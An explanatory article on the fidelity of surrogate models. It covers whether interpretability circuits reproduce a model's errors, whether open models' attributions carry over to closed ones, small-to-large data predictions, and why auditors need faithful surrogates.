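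Near-ties explain part of the difference, since a model's first choice tends to have a smaller lead when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model's first choice had a similar lead. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% in the matched sample, below the 54.9% for errors. For the hand-built circuit in GPT-2, agreement in the matched sample was still 94.9% on correct answers and 14.8% on errors, so near-ties can't account for its failure.

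Some circuits did reproduce errors well. On a task of completing Python function documentation, one automatically selected circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. But a small difference between these two percentages doesn't always mean that a circuit is faithful. For the hand-built circuit on the same task, a different choice of replacement values reduced the difference from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mostly by lowering agreement on correct answers from 77.1% to 47.2%.

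### Repairing the missing errors

The researchers tried several repairs, with mixed success:

| Repair | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Give errors half of the weight when selecting the circuit | 9.3% → 37.0% | 98.7% → 91.0% |
| Select the circuit on 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 9.3% → 44.2% | 98.7% → 91.4% |
| Add a fixed correction to each answer's score | 38.5% → 62.8% | 59.3% → 70.3% |
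| Restore omitted attention heads | 14.2% → 75.1% | 99.3% → 98.9% |

The first two repairs were made to an automatically selected circuit in GPT-2, and they lost many correct answers. The third, made to a circuit in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and tested on science questions, improved both figures. But it changed only the final scores, so the circuit's computation was no closer to the original's. For GPT-2, replacement values taken from prompts with errors also seemed to help, until the researchers found that pushing the output towards the wrong name worked at least as well.

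The last repair made 63 additions to the hand-built GPT-2 circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered. On 26,000 new prompts, the repaired circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that number would have seen almost no improvement.

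Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone. When the researchers replaced this information with information from the same sentence with "a snack" as the object, the repaired circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The original circuit has no route from the object to the answer, so an auditor who studied it could not have found that the object contributes to GPT-2's errors.

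The top-1 agreement test of Ameisen and colleagues and the code tests of Friedman and colleagues could not have detected this kind of failure, because both excluded the original model's errors.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared successes, but they aren't proof. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more alike. A test of error agreement therefore needs a control, just as a test of overall agreement does.

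### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Researchers who can't inspect a commercial model's internals sometimes study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. The open model is then a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings carry over, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

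The main task was to answer true-or-false questions about a short passage. For each model, the researchers recorded the log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time and used the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. They measured agreement between models by the squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

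For a typical pair of models, agreement was 0.718 on predictions and 0.451 on attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on attributions to 0.168. Noise can't explain the sentence-level result, because repeated measurements of the same attributions agreed at 0.913 or better.

The researchers could also examine internal changes in the open models. A deletion shifts the model's final representation, and its effect on the answer depends on the size of the shift and how far it points along the direction that separates "true" from "false". Agreement between models was high for the size (0.843) but low for the alignment with that direction (0.201). The models also attended to the same parts of the text (0.904), yet the attention in one model predicted almost nothing about the attributions in another (0.002). Similar attention patterns are therefore poor evidence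 that an explanation will carry over to another model.

Much of the agreement on predictions arose because both models were accurate. Suppose two models have log-odds of about 3 when the right answer is "true" and about −3 when it is "false", plus unrelated random variation with a variance of 1. If the two answers are equally common, the squared correlation is 0.81, even though it is zero within each group. When Chlenski and colleagues analysed the groups separately, agreement on predictions fell to 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false", about the same as agreement on attributions (0.428 and 0.429). On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did. This comparison is less reliable because selecting correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

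An open model can still help explain a closed one on some prompts. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5 14B, that model identified the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, and picking one by word overlap succeeded 63% of the time. On the other two thirds of prompts, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which its explanations carried over. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 models, which don't give users the probabilities the method requires.

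### Inaccurate models that predict a larger one

A surrogate can be useful even when its accuracy is poor. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether small models can predict how a change in training data will affect a larger model. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on the same tests. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for a model with 760 million, although the smaller models were trained with 175 times less computing power.

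This held even on two tests, HellaSwag and COPA, where small models did no better than random guessing. A model's loss can fall while its chosen answer stays wrong. For example, better data might raise a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.10 to 0.15, with another answer still ranked first. The same data might raise a large model's probability from 0.5 to 0.6.

The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, which used 370 times less computing power. Each correlation is based on only ten datasets, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

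These results don't contradict those of Chlenski and colleagues, because Khaddaj and colleagues mainly compare how average losses change from one training set to another, while Chlenski and colleagues compare fixed models' responses to individual prompts. A small model can help someone decide which dataset to buy even if it can't help explain why the large model gave a particular answer.

### Who needs the original's errors?

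A company that wants a cheaper spam filter has no reason to preserve the old filter's mistakes. Task risk is the right measure for this company, and a surrogate that corrects the original is an improvement. The main danger is that the benchmark doesn't match the work the surrogate will actually do. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models that changed many of the original's answers were significantly worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4, even when their benchmark accuracy held up. Low fidelity can therefore be a useful warning even for someone who cares only about quality.

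Some users who want speed need exact agreement too. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model generate every token. In the simplest version, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it is the one it would have chosen. It rejects any other token, even a better one, so the small model's accuracy matters only where it produces agreement. Felicio adds two other cases: stored answers that must stay valid after a model changes, and tests that compare a new version of a system with the old one.

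Auditors most need a surrogate to reproduce the original model's errors. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one district. A surrogate that approves them is more accurate, but an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the bank treats the district fairly.

*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) describes a way to use accuracy in an audit without confusing it with fidelity. The auditor trains one transparent model on the bank's risk scores and another of the same type on whether borrowers actually repaid. If the first predicts high risk for the district and the second doesn't, the difference suggests that the bank's model is wrong. The comparison works only if the first model is faithful to the bank's scores and the second is accurate about repayment, so the auditor has to check both.

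Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, apply a similar separation to explanations such as LIME's. They add up the effects an explanation assigns to each feature, then score the resulting predictions separately against the original model's outputs and the true outcomes. In their main test, they fit only the average level. If they instead trained a flexible model on the explanation, it could learn about the task from the data and score well on accuracy even if the explanation described the original badly.
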